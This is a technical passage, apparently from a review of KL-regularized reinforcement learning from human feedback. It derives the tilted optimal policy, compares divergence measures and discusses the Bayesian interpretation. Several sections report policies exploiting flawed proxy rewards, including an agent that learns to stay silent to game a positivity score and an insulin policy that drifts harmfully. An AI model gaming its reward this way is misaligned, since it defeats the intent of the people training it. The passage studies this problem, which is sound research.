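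*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested a similar effect outside language. The experimenters held a reference policy's average action fixed while making its actions less and less variable. The KL term and the training gradients exploded, and learning became unstable. A policy that is good on average can therefore still be a poor reference if its actions vary too little.

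### From tokens to whole responses

Nobody can sum over every possible response, but the divergence breaks down into one term per token. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. Averaging both sides over responses sampled from the policy gives the chain rule:

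KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_t E[ KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y_<t) ) ], with y_<t sampled from π

At each position, the policy and the base model each give a distribution over the vocabulary, and the KL divergence between the two is easy to calculate. The divergence over whole responses is the sum of these per-token divergences, averaged over responses that the policy writes. Training software estimates this average from a sample of responses.

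KL divergence weights the divergence at each token by how often the policy produces the preceding text. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the reference policy begins its answer with "No" 90% of the time and "Yes" 10% of the time. The policy begins with the same probabilities and differs only after "Yes", where it gives probability 0.5 to a next token that the reference policy gives 0.001. The divergence at that second token is 2.76 nats, but the policy begins with "Yes" only a tenth of the time, so the total divergence is 0.28 nats.

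If training also reverses the first token, so that the policy says "Yes" 90% of the time, the first token contributes 1.76 nats and the second contributes 0.9 × 2.76 = 2.49, for a total of 4.24. Software that computed the per-token divergences on text written by the reference policy would still give the second token a weight of 0.1 and report 2.03, less than half the true figure.

Some papers and training logs report divergence per token, and others report it per response. The per-response figure is much larger. For example, an average of 0.04 nats per token amounts to 10 nats per response when responses are 250 tokens long.

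An experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows why the total KL divergence matters. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, was both the student and the reference policy. The reward was high when the student's replies sounded positive, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, after which the student tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5.

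Starting this pattern added a lot of KL divergence, but continuing it added almost none, because Mixtral predicts more empty turns once a transcript contains several. The agent therefore used most of its KL budget in the first few turns. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, the divergence per token fell, but the share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. They advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

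The total KL divergence over a response grows with the response's length, even when the average divergence per token stays the same. A policy that writes longer responses will therefore usually have a larger total, so comparing two training runs by this measure also requires knowing their response lengths.

### How large a nat is

To get a sense of scale, take a response that the reference policy gives with probability q and raise it to probability p, leaving the other responses in proportion. This costs

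p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose the base model produces a particular response one time in a million. Raising its probability to 50% gives a KL divergence of 6.2 nats, and raising it to 100% gives 13.8. Raising it to 10% gives only 1.1 nats, and 1% gives 0.08. The last figure is worrying if the response is dangerous, because the policy would produce it ten thousand times as often as before, yet the divergence would hardly be visible on a typical training chart.

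Best-of-n sampling provides another yardstick. The software draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them and keeps the best. No training takes place, but the procedure has a sampling distribution of its own, whose divergence from the reference policy has a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived from each response's rank u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. The rank of a single sample from the reference policy is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The rank of the best of n samples has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the log ratio of the two densities is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u over the winning responses is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly with n, from 1.8 nats for n = 16 to 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

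Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most give the better output every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

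The derivation fails here because it assumes a continuous range of ranks, with no two samples ever the same. In the four-response example, best-of-16 has a true divergence of 0.87 nats, less than half of the formula's 1.84. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference policy's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a trillion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most about two millionths of a nat. So the formula is accurate for long free-form answers with distinct scores but unreliable for multiple-choice questions. It also fails for pass-or-fail rewards, where many responses tie. If a quarter of the reference policy's responses pass, the KL divergence of best-of-n never exceeds log 4, or about 1.4 nats.

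Best-of-n also shows how much the two directions of KL divergence can differ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the corresponding bound for KL(π_ref ‖ π) as n − 1 − log n. For n = 1,000, this bound is 992 nats, compared with 5.9 in the objective's direction. This gap arises because half of the reference policy's responses score below its median, and best-of-1,000 practically never returns one of them.

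### Changes that matter and changes that do not

KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of responses, not on their meaning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that some changes to a policy therefore increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy reward or the true reward. They add that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while increasing the divergence only slightly.

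Suppose a reference policy chooses between British and American spelling with equal probability for each word where the two differ, and a typical response contains twenty such words. A policy that always uses British spelling has moved by 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats. That is about eight times the 1.76 nats it took to reverse the answer about the two medicines, even though the spelling change is harmless and the reversal is dangerous.

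Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to reach the point where that reward starts to fall. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, while reinforcement learning changes the policy repeatedly, sometimes in ways that have little to do with the reward. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how hard different methods have optimised, though they found that it tracked progress well within a single method.

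### Other measures of distance

Researchers have proposed several replacements, which differ mainly in the changes they forbid. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences |π − π_ref|, which is the amount of probability that has moved. Chi-squared divergence is the policy's average of the ratio π/π_ref, minus 1, so it uses the ratio itself where KL divergence uses its logarithm. The table gives the cost of four changes, with the other responses kept in proportion:

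| Change | KL (nats) | Total variation | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop half of what the reference policy produces | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Raise a one-in-a-million response to 1% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Raise a one-in-a-million response to 50% | 6.2 | 0.50 | 250,000 |
| Raise a response with probability zero to 1% | infinite | 0.01 | infinite |

A limit on **total variation** prevents large shifts of probability but does not depend on how unlikely the favoured response is under the reference policy. With a limit of 0.1 in the four-response example, the best policy moves ten percentage points from A to D, and it would do the same if the reference policy never gave D. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, under such a limit, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely. If the highest-scoring behaviour is an exploit, the best policy therefore moves probability only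 to the exploit, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most the square root of KL/2, so if the KL divergence is at most 0.02 nats, total variation is at most 0.1. From 2 nats upwards, the inequality gives no information, because the bound is at least 1 and total variation never exceeds 1.

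The evidence for total variation comes from a different use, limiting how far a policy moves in one training step. PPO, a standard training algorithm, limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can work badly with a large vocabulary. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, which PPO blocks, although the change is only about one percentage point. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which PPO typically allows, although the change is 19 points.

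Qi and colleagues replaced the limit on the ratio with a limit on either total variation or KL divergence, and both versions trained faster and more stably on competition mathematics. This is good evidence against limiting the ratio, but it doesn't favour total variation over KL. They measured distance from the policy that had just produced the samples, so a rare token could still become common over many steps.

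**Chi-squared divergence** forbids large increases in the probability of rare responses, and the case for it rests on the errors of a learned reward. The policy's average error equals the reference policy's average of the error multiplied by π/π_ref. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√( (1 + chi-squared) × average squared error on the reference policy's responses )

The designers can estimate the last factor because people labelled responses of that kind. A limit on chi-squared divergence therefore limits the reward model's average error on the new policy's responses, but a limit on KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee.

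Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) build a training method on this argument in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000. Their penalty adds chi-squared to KL, which lowers the limit to about 11, ignoring constant factors.

One experiment compared the new method with DPO, which trains a policy directly on people's comparisons and has a KL penalty built in. Both methods were used to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. After one pass through the data at β = 0.05, the win rates were 56.5% for the new method and 55.8% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, they were 48.0% for the new method and 38.0% for DPO. At β = 0.005, the win rates after four passes were 51.6% for the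 new method and 0.5% for DPO.

The last comparison is not quite fair, because the same β is a stronger penalty under the new method, which kept the policy much closer to the reference policy. The two methods performed about equally well at their best settings. The benefit of chi-squared here was protection against a badly chosen β or too much training.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a chatbot against a weak reward model and judged it with a stronger one. They found a similarly small advantage for the chi-squared penalty over the KL penalty, and using either one mattered far more than the choice between them. The true reward, as measured by the stronger model, was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty, 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 after training with no penalty.

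**Distance between the states visited** matters when actions change later states. Laidlaw and colleagues used a simulation in which a policy gives insulin to diabetic patients and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that always gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy looks almost identical to it at each step, but the small shortfalls accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the difference in how often the two policies reach each state, such as a particular glucose level.

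On the glucose task, where higher scores are better, the reference policy scored −72.6. Training with a KL penalty on the policy's actions did not improve on this, scoring −73.4. A KL penalty on the combinations of states and actions reached gave −48.9, and a chi-squared penalty gave −47.6. Training directly on the true reward gave −43.4. Penalties on the states visited also did better than penalties on actions in simulations of traffic and a pandemic and in a small grid world.

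The method is harder to use because the distance can't be calculated directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to estimate it. The method would change nothing for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, since the response is the only action and the two distances are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distances to differ once language models hold long conversations or use tools, because an early action then affects what the model has to respond to later.

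## The combined objective and its exact solution

With KL divergence as the measure of distance, the reward and the penalty combine into one objective:

J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both terms are averages over prompts. The coefficient β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, moving 10 nats away from the reference policy increases the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 1 point.

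For any β above zero, exactly one policy maximises J_β. It is called the tilted distribution, written π*, and its probabilities are found by multiplying the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. Nobody can list these probabilities for a real language model, but training would reach this policy if it worked perfectly, so π* shows what a choice of β means.

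### A penalty or a budget

Designers can also set a limit on the divergence, K, and look for the best policy within it:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K

A Lagrange multiplier connects this problem to the penalised one. The method replaces the limit with a price β on each nat, then looks for the price at which the best policy uses exactly K nats. The expression to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β × (KL(π ‖ π_ref) − K)

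The term βK is the same for every policy, so at a given price the best policy is the one that maximises J_β. To find it for a single prompt, add a second multiplier, ν, to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β × (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) − ν = 0

Since β and ν are the same for every response, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the tilted distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the penalised solution this way. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under a divergence budget K, the unique best policy is the tilted distribution whose divergence equals K. In the four-response example, a budget of 0.24 nats corresponds to β = 1, and a budget of 0.30 nats to β = 0.92.

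Each penalty also corresponds to a limit on divergence. Suppose the best policy at some β has a divergence of K nats from the reference policy. No other policy within K nats can earn more reward, because its J_β would then be higher than the best policy's. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) gives the same argument for a related constraint, and notes that the match between a penalty and a limit depends on the prompt, the reward and the base model. If a limit is too loose to matter, the matching β is zero. For example, a policy that always gives D is log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, from the reference policy, so any limit above that has no effect on reward maximisation.

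At the optimum, β is also the rate at which the best possible reward rises as the budget grows. Raising the budget from 0.24 to 0.30 nats lowers β from 1 to 0.92 and raises the best possible reward from 1.95 to 2.01, a little under 1 point per nat.

The two forms are equivalent only once the rewards are known and training reaches the optimum. A designer who fixes β learns the divergence only after training. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Since each β has only one optimum, some of those runs must have stopped short of it. The differences made the models hard to compare, so for the style tasks judged by people, the team set a target divergence of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive tone. For summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

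A budget also limits how far the policy can move from the base model, however large the error in the reward, whereas a large enough reward outweighs the penalty at any fixed β. Suppose the reward model scores D at 40 instead of 4. With β fixed at 1, the best policy produces D almost every time. With a budget of 0.24 nats, it produces D about 14% of the time, compared with 10% when the score was 4.

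A budget works poorly when there is little reward to gain. If the four rewards were a thousand times smaller, the ranking of policies by average reward would not change, so the best policy within 0.24 nats would be the same. It would be just as far from the reference policy, for a thousandth of the improvement in average reward. With a penalty of β = 1 instead, the best policy would be almost the same as the reference policy.

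Neither form corrects the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection to KL control in general, arguing that maximising a flawed proxy over a smaller set of policies is still maximising a flawed proxy, and that improving the reward is the more direct remedy. This is correct but incomplete, because designers rarely know in advance which scores are wrong, and limiting how far the policy moves from the base model works without that knowledge.

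### Deriving the solution

Setting a derivative to zero only finds a candidate. A rearrangement of the objective shows that no other policy does as well, and how far each one falls short. For one prompt, define

Z = Σ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the reweighted probabilities, so dividing by it makes them sum to 1. Now start from the objective, written as sums over responses:

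J_β(π) = Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

Take −β outside both sums:

J_β(π) = −β × Σ π(y) × [ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Because r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J_β(π) = −β × Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) )

By the definition of π*, the denominator equals Z × π*(y). Z is the same for every response, so its logarithm comes out of the sum:

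J_β(π) = β × log Z − β × Σ π(y) × log( π(y)/π*(y) )

The last sum is a KL divergence, this time from the tilted distribution:

J_β(π) = β × [ log Z − KL(π ‖ π*) ]

The policy appears only in the last term, a KL divergence that reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only maximizer, and the maximum value is β log Z. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this and several other classical results without calculus, using one line of algebra and the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Physicists know π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and it is also the solution in KL control. Dymetman remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. It also has the form of Bayes's rule, with the reference policy as the prior.

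By the identity, every other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β × KL(π ‖ π*), which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls its regret. (That paper, like some others, writes β for the inverse of the coefficient used here, so a large β there means a weak penalty.) The policy used earlier to illustrate KL divergence, with probabilities 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, has an expected reward of 2.00 and a KL divergence of 0.299 nats from the base model. At β = 1 its J_β is 1.701, while the maximum is 1.709. The difference, 0.0085, equals the policy's KL divergence from π* because β is 1.

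Maximising reward minus the penalty is equivalent to bringing the policy as close as possible to a particular distribution. If the network cannot represent that distribution, training pushes it towards the policy it can represent with the smallest divergence from the distribution. That policy may be much less varied than the distribution itself.

### Z and the scale of the reward

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses to a prompt, so each prompt has its own Z. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes Z as intractable, since computing it exactly means scoring every possible response.

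We can estimate Z by sampling from the reference policy, but a few rare responses may account for much of it. In the four-response example at β = 0.5, D contributes 29.8 of a total of 60.3. A batch of 50 samples has a 61% chance of containing no D, and the estimate from such a batch is about half the true value. Z can also be infinite when neither the length of responses nor the size of rewards is limited. An upper bound on the reward rules this out, as Dymetman notes, and so does a limit on length.

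Comparing two responses to the same prompt doesn't require Z, because it cancels:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) × exp( (r(y) − r(y′))/β )

β determines how much extra reward a response needs to offset being rare under the reference policy. The optimal policy makes a rarer response as likely as a common one when the rarer response's reward is higher by β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. For a response a thousand times rarer, the difference is 0.69 points of reward at β = 0.1 and 6.9 at β = 1.

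Adding a constant to every score still has no effect on the optimal policy once the penalty is included. If the constant is 5, both exp(r/β) and Z grow by the factor exp(5/β), so π* does not change. As Zhao points out, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a medical question, while leaving the scores of answers to cooking questions unchanged, leads to the same policy. This matters because human comparisons are always between responses to the same prompt, so they cannot determine these constants.

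Multiplying the reward by a constant changes the solution. The reward and β appear in the formula only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every score is the same as halving β, and a value such as β = 0.1 means nothing until the scale of the reward is known. Ziegler and colleagues kept that scale consistent across training by shifting and scaling each reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses. Otherwise, retraining the reward model could have changed the strength of the penalty even with β held fixed.

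For a response of a single token, the solution adds r/β to the token's logit. Longer responses are harder because the policy has to choose each token before the reward arrives at the end. The probability of each token under π* is its probability under π_ref multiplied by a look-ahead factor. This factor is the average of exp(r/β) over continuations sampled from the reference policy after that token, divided by the same average taken before the token.

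Suppose a model is equally likely to begin a solution with "add" or "subtract". It reaches the correct answer 40% of the time after "add" and never after "subtract". The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.5. The look-ahead average is 0.6 + 0.4 × e² = 3.56 after "add" and 1 after "subtract". The tilted distribution therefore gives "add" a probability of 3.56/(3.56 + 1), or 78%, as the first word, although neither word earns a reward.

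Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, compute these factors for a simplified model in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens and the reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring stretches of text. Repeated matrix multiplication is then enough to find the factors, and in long texts the adjusted token probabilities hardly vary between positions until near the end. This method does not work when a reward model scores the response as a whole, which is one reason designers train a policy instead of adjusting the reference policy's probabilities token by token.

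### The four responses, solved

At β = 1, the calculation for the four-response example takes three steps. The reweighted values are

- A: 0.50 × e¹ = 1.36
- B: 0.30 × e² = 2.22
- C: 0.19 × e² = 1.40
- D: 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.55

Their sum, Z, is 5.53. Dividing each value by Z gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10. The same steps for other values of β give the following results:

| β | A | B | C | D | Expected proxy reward | KL (nats) | J_β |
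|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.52 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 1.70 | 0.05 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.95 | 0.24 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 2.93 | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 3.97 | 4.46 | 2.85 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.61 | 4 |

When β is very large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 for every response, and the policy stays close to the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the largest reward outweighs any difference in reference probability, and the policy approaches the one that maximises reward alone.

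The probabilities change unevenly between these limits. Halving β from 2 to 1 raises D's probability by 7 percentage points, and halving β again to 0.5 raises it by another 40. D becomes more likely than A once β falls below 0.77, and more likely than B below 0.59. As β decreases, B first gains probability from A and then loses it to D. The ratio of B's probability to C's stays at 30 to 19 throughout because their rewards are equal.

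The steepness matters if the reward is wrong. Suppose D's score of 4 is a mistake and its true reward is 0. The average true reward is then 1.48 for the reference policy, 1.56 at both β = 2 and β = 1, 0.95 at β = 0.5 and 0.03 at β = 0.25. A moderate penalty lets the policy move from A to the better responses B and C while D is still rare. With a weaker penalty, D becomes common enough to pull the average below the reference policy's. The proxy reward and J_β both keep rising as β falls, so neither shows where the true reward starts to drop.

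### Yes-or-no rewards and the filtered model

The solution is simpler when the reward is verifiable and is either 1 or 0, a case that *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works out in full. Reward alone does not distinguish between policies that are always correct, just as it does not distinguish between tied responses such as B and C. Dymetman's example has five responses, with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. Every policy that gives only those three earns an average reward of 1, whatever their proportions.

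One of these policies is the filtered model, which is the reference policy restricted to correct responses. We can sample from it by drawing responses from the reference policy until one is correct. In the example, the three correct responses have probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 under the filtered model, in the same proportions as under the reference policy.

The filtered model is the closest fully correct policy to the reference policy. To see why, let s be the share of the reference policy's responses that are correct. On those responses, the reference probability equals s times the filtered model's probability. For any fully correct policy, substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

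KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ filtered model) + log(1/s)

The smallest possible value is log(1/s), and only the filtered model reaches it. In the example, the filtered model is 0.69 nats from the base model, while a policy that always gives the first response is 2.30 nats from it. The filtered model therefore scores 1.61 × β higher on the penalised objective.

The tilted distribution multiplies the probability of every correct response by one factor, exp(1/β)/Z, and that of every incorrect response by another, 1/Z. The proportions within each group never change. If p is the new success rate, then

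p = s × exp(1/β) / Z and 1 − p = (1 − s) / Z

Dividing one by the other removes Z:

p/(1 − p) = exp(1/β) × s/(1 − s)

So the solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). Raising the success rate from 20% to 80% takes the odds from 1 to 4 against to 4 to 1 in favour, a factor of 16. That requires β = 1/log 16, or about 0.36. The divergence is

0.8 × log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.8) = 0.83 nats

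As β approaches zero, p approaches 1 and the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model. Raising p from 20% to 100% requires a divergence of log 5, or 1.61 nats, and moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the reward. If a trained policy is 10 nats from the reference policy on such a prompt, most of that divergence was not needed for correctness.

Dymetman argues that designers would do better to choose a target success rate than a value of β. To reach 90%, β has to be about 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.46 if it succeeds half the time. If it already succeeds 90% of the time, no tilt is needed. Two teams that use the same β with different base models are therefore targeting different success rates. But to choose β this way, designers first have to estimate s, the reference policy's success rate, by checking a batch of its responses.

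The estimate is more complicated when prompts vary in difficulty. Suppose the reference policy answers one prompt correctly 1% of the time and another half the time. With β = 0.5, the odds of a correct answer on both rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, and the success rates become 7% and 88%. The divergences are 0.08 and 0.33 nats, an average of 0.20. Limiting the divergence to 0.20 nats on each prompt separately would give success rates of 12% and 81%. The shared β yields a higher average, 47.5% compared with 46.5%, because it allows more divergence on prompts where each nat adds more reward. Designers who care most about the hardest problems may still prefer separate limits.

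A small β only weakly favors the filtered model over other fully correct policies. As β approaches 0, the solution approaches the filtered model, but the filtered model's advantage in J_β is proportional to β, so it shrinks too and disappears at β = 0. In the five-response example with β = 0.001, J_β is only 0.0016 higher for the filtered model than for the single-response policy, a difference that random variation in training could easily hide.

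Designers cannot avoid this by replacing π* with the filtered model as the target of the same KL divergence. KL(π ‖ filtered model) is infinite because every network they could train assigns some probability to wrong responses, and the filtered model assigns them none. The divergence in the other direction, KL(filtered model ‖ π), is finite, so Dymetman recommends it as a target. However, estimating it requires samples from the filtered model, which take a lot of computation to generate when correct responses are rare.

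### How close training comes to the optimum

Ziegler and colleagues checked their trained policies against the exact solution. They used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and took the reward from the Amazon review classifier instead of human labels, so the reward function was known. To estimate the optimum for a given β, they drew many continuations from the reference policy and weighted each by exp(r/β). They then compared the trained policies' reward with the estimated optimal reward at the same KL divergence.

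After training on 2 million continuations, the policies earned clearly less than the optimum. Longer training mostly closed the gap. The main experiments, which used human judgments, also trained on 2 million continuations, so those policies were probably below their optimum too.

Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy stays within the divergence budget and its reward is within ε of the best possible, its divergence from the tilted distribution π* is at most ε/β. A policy within the budget that nearly matches π* in reward must therefore resemble π*. The guarantee weakens as the penalty β shrinks. If the reward falls short by 0.05 points, the two distributions are at most 0.05 nats apart at β = 1, but could be 5 nats apart at β = 0.01.

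The comparison covers only moderate divergences. Weighting samples from the reference policy works when those samples include the responses that π* favours, and the number of samples required grows roughly as e to the power of the divergence, from about 3,000 at 8 nats to about 500 million at 20. Ziegler and colleagues could not feasibly estimate the optimum at the largest divergences their trained policies reached. The policies' rewards were still rising there, but without that estimate nobody could tell how far they were below the highest reward possible at the same divergence.

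## Reading the solution as Bayesian updating, and other ways to reach it

The tilted distribution has the form of Bayes's rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis and rescales the results to sum to 1. In their paper on KL penalties as Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution as an actual posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence, and training as a way to approximate that posterior. They also suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for aligning language models.

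The suggestion is doubtful, but the Bayesian reading is useful even to people who reject it. It separates the distribution designers want from the method they use to reach it, and reinforcement learning is only one of several methods.

### The reward as evidence

Evidence has to be evidence of something. In his doctoral thesis, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, introduces a yes-or-no event, O = 1, which we can read as "this response is good enough". With β included, its probability is

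P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β)

A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward can be above zero. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward ensures this without changing the solution. In the four-response example, the rewards 1, 2, 2 and 4 become −3, −2, −2 and 0. At β = 1, the probabilities of O = 1 are 0.05, 0.135, 0.135 and 1. A response drawn from the reference policy is good enough 10.1% of the time, and D accounts for 1 percentage point of that. Bayes's rule therefore gives D a probability of 0.01/0.101, or 10%, the same as in the tilted distribution.

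Training also has a Bayesian interpretation. With the rewards shifted in this way, Z is the overall probability of O = 1, so J_β/β is at most the logarithm of that probability. Statisticians call such a quantity an evidence lower bound. Adjusting a model's parameters to raise it is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that can't be computed.

The Bayesian reading is exact for some rewards. If r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the solution is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) recommend building rewards this way, by asking people how likely a response is to have some property and taking the logarithm of the answer.

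Bradley-Terry scores also have a natural meaning at β = 1. The tilt multiplies the odds of one response over another by the odds that a labeler prefers it. If 72% of labelers prefer the first response, the factor is 2.6. At β = 0.1, the factor is 2.6 to the tenth power, or about 12,600, as if the same judgment counted ten times, which Bayes's rule does not justify. Korbak and colleagues themselves say, in their paper with Dymetman on distribution matching, that β lacks "a clear meaning" in this role.

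The exponential is also a choice, and Levine (2018) admits in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on the general framework, that it may at first seem "peculiar and arbitrary". If we instead set the probability of O = 1 to r/4, which also rises with the reward and reaches 1 for D, the posterior probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.33, 0.39, 0.25 and 0.03. This is an equally good Bayesian update, but it gives D only about a quarter of the probability that the tilted distribution does. The Bayesian view therefore explains where the KL penalty comes from, as Korbak and colleagues say it does, only if we have already chosen the exponential, and the main reason to choose it is that it leads to the penalised objective.

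Korbak and colleagues list two other weaknesses of the Bayesian reading. It gives little guidance on settings such as β, and it does not explain an observation by Bai and colleagues that average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The second weakness may be smaller than they suggest. If the reference policy's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average reward of the tilted distribution at a divergence of K nats is σ × √(2K) higher than the reference policy's. But this result follows from the formula for the tilted distribution and does not depend on the Bayesian reading.

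### Whether reinforcement learning is the wrong frame

Korbak and colleagues base their case on a "double dissociation", a form of argument from neuropsychology. If one patient has lost only speech and another only comprehension, the two abilities must be separate. Their version runs:

1. Reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation leads to degenerate text.
2. Divergence minimisation without reinforcement learning works well.
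3. So KL-penalised training succeeds because it minimises a divergence, and not because it maximises reward.

To support the first premise, defenders cite repetitive or broken text from models trained on reward in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and programming. Critics reply that training can also keep the text sensible without an explicit penalty, by changing the policy a little at a time or stopping early. Defenders answer that these methods are implicit KL penalties. Hubinger and colleagues think the difference may matter little in practice, but they doubt that the mathematical equivalence with Bayesian inference extends to implicit limits. Their doubt is reasonable, since stopping training early does not target a particular posterior.

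The second premise rests mainly on generative distributional control (GDC), a method that moves the policy towards a chosen distribution without maximising expected reward. But GDC still needs a score or a constraint to define that distribution. Without one, the closest distribution to the reference policy is the reference policy itself, and training changes nothing. So the second half of the dissociation removes reward maximisation as the training method but still depends on a reward.

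So the conclusion doesn't follow. It also credits one description of the calculation over another, although maximising J_β and minimising KL(π ‖ π*) are the same problem. The weaker claim that the reinforcement learning framing gives no reason for the penalty still holds. Rewriting the objective as a plain average reward requires the "reward" r − β log(π/π_ref), which changes whenever the policy does. But Korbak and colleagues show that the extra term this adds to the gradient averages to zero, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms work without modification.

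Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the base model is for. Some alignment researchers see staying close to it as a shortcut. They think a model should give the answer that looks best given what it knows, and that choosing at random among worse answers does not help. If designers want ten different drafts, they can reward each draft for differing from the earlier ones.

Korbak answers in his thesis that designers will never be certain they have the right reward. Text written by people contains a lot of information about what people want, and a model that stays close to that text may act in ways that people can understand. But Korbak says that language models also learn insults, falsehoods and private information from the same text.

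He also thinks of alignment as a series of updates, in which the posterior from one stage of training becomes the prior for the next. The formula supports this, because tilting by one reward and then by a second, with the same β, gives the same distribution as tilting once by their sum. The order of the stages therefore would not matter if each reached its optimum.

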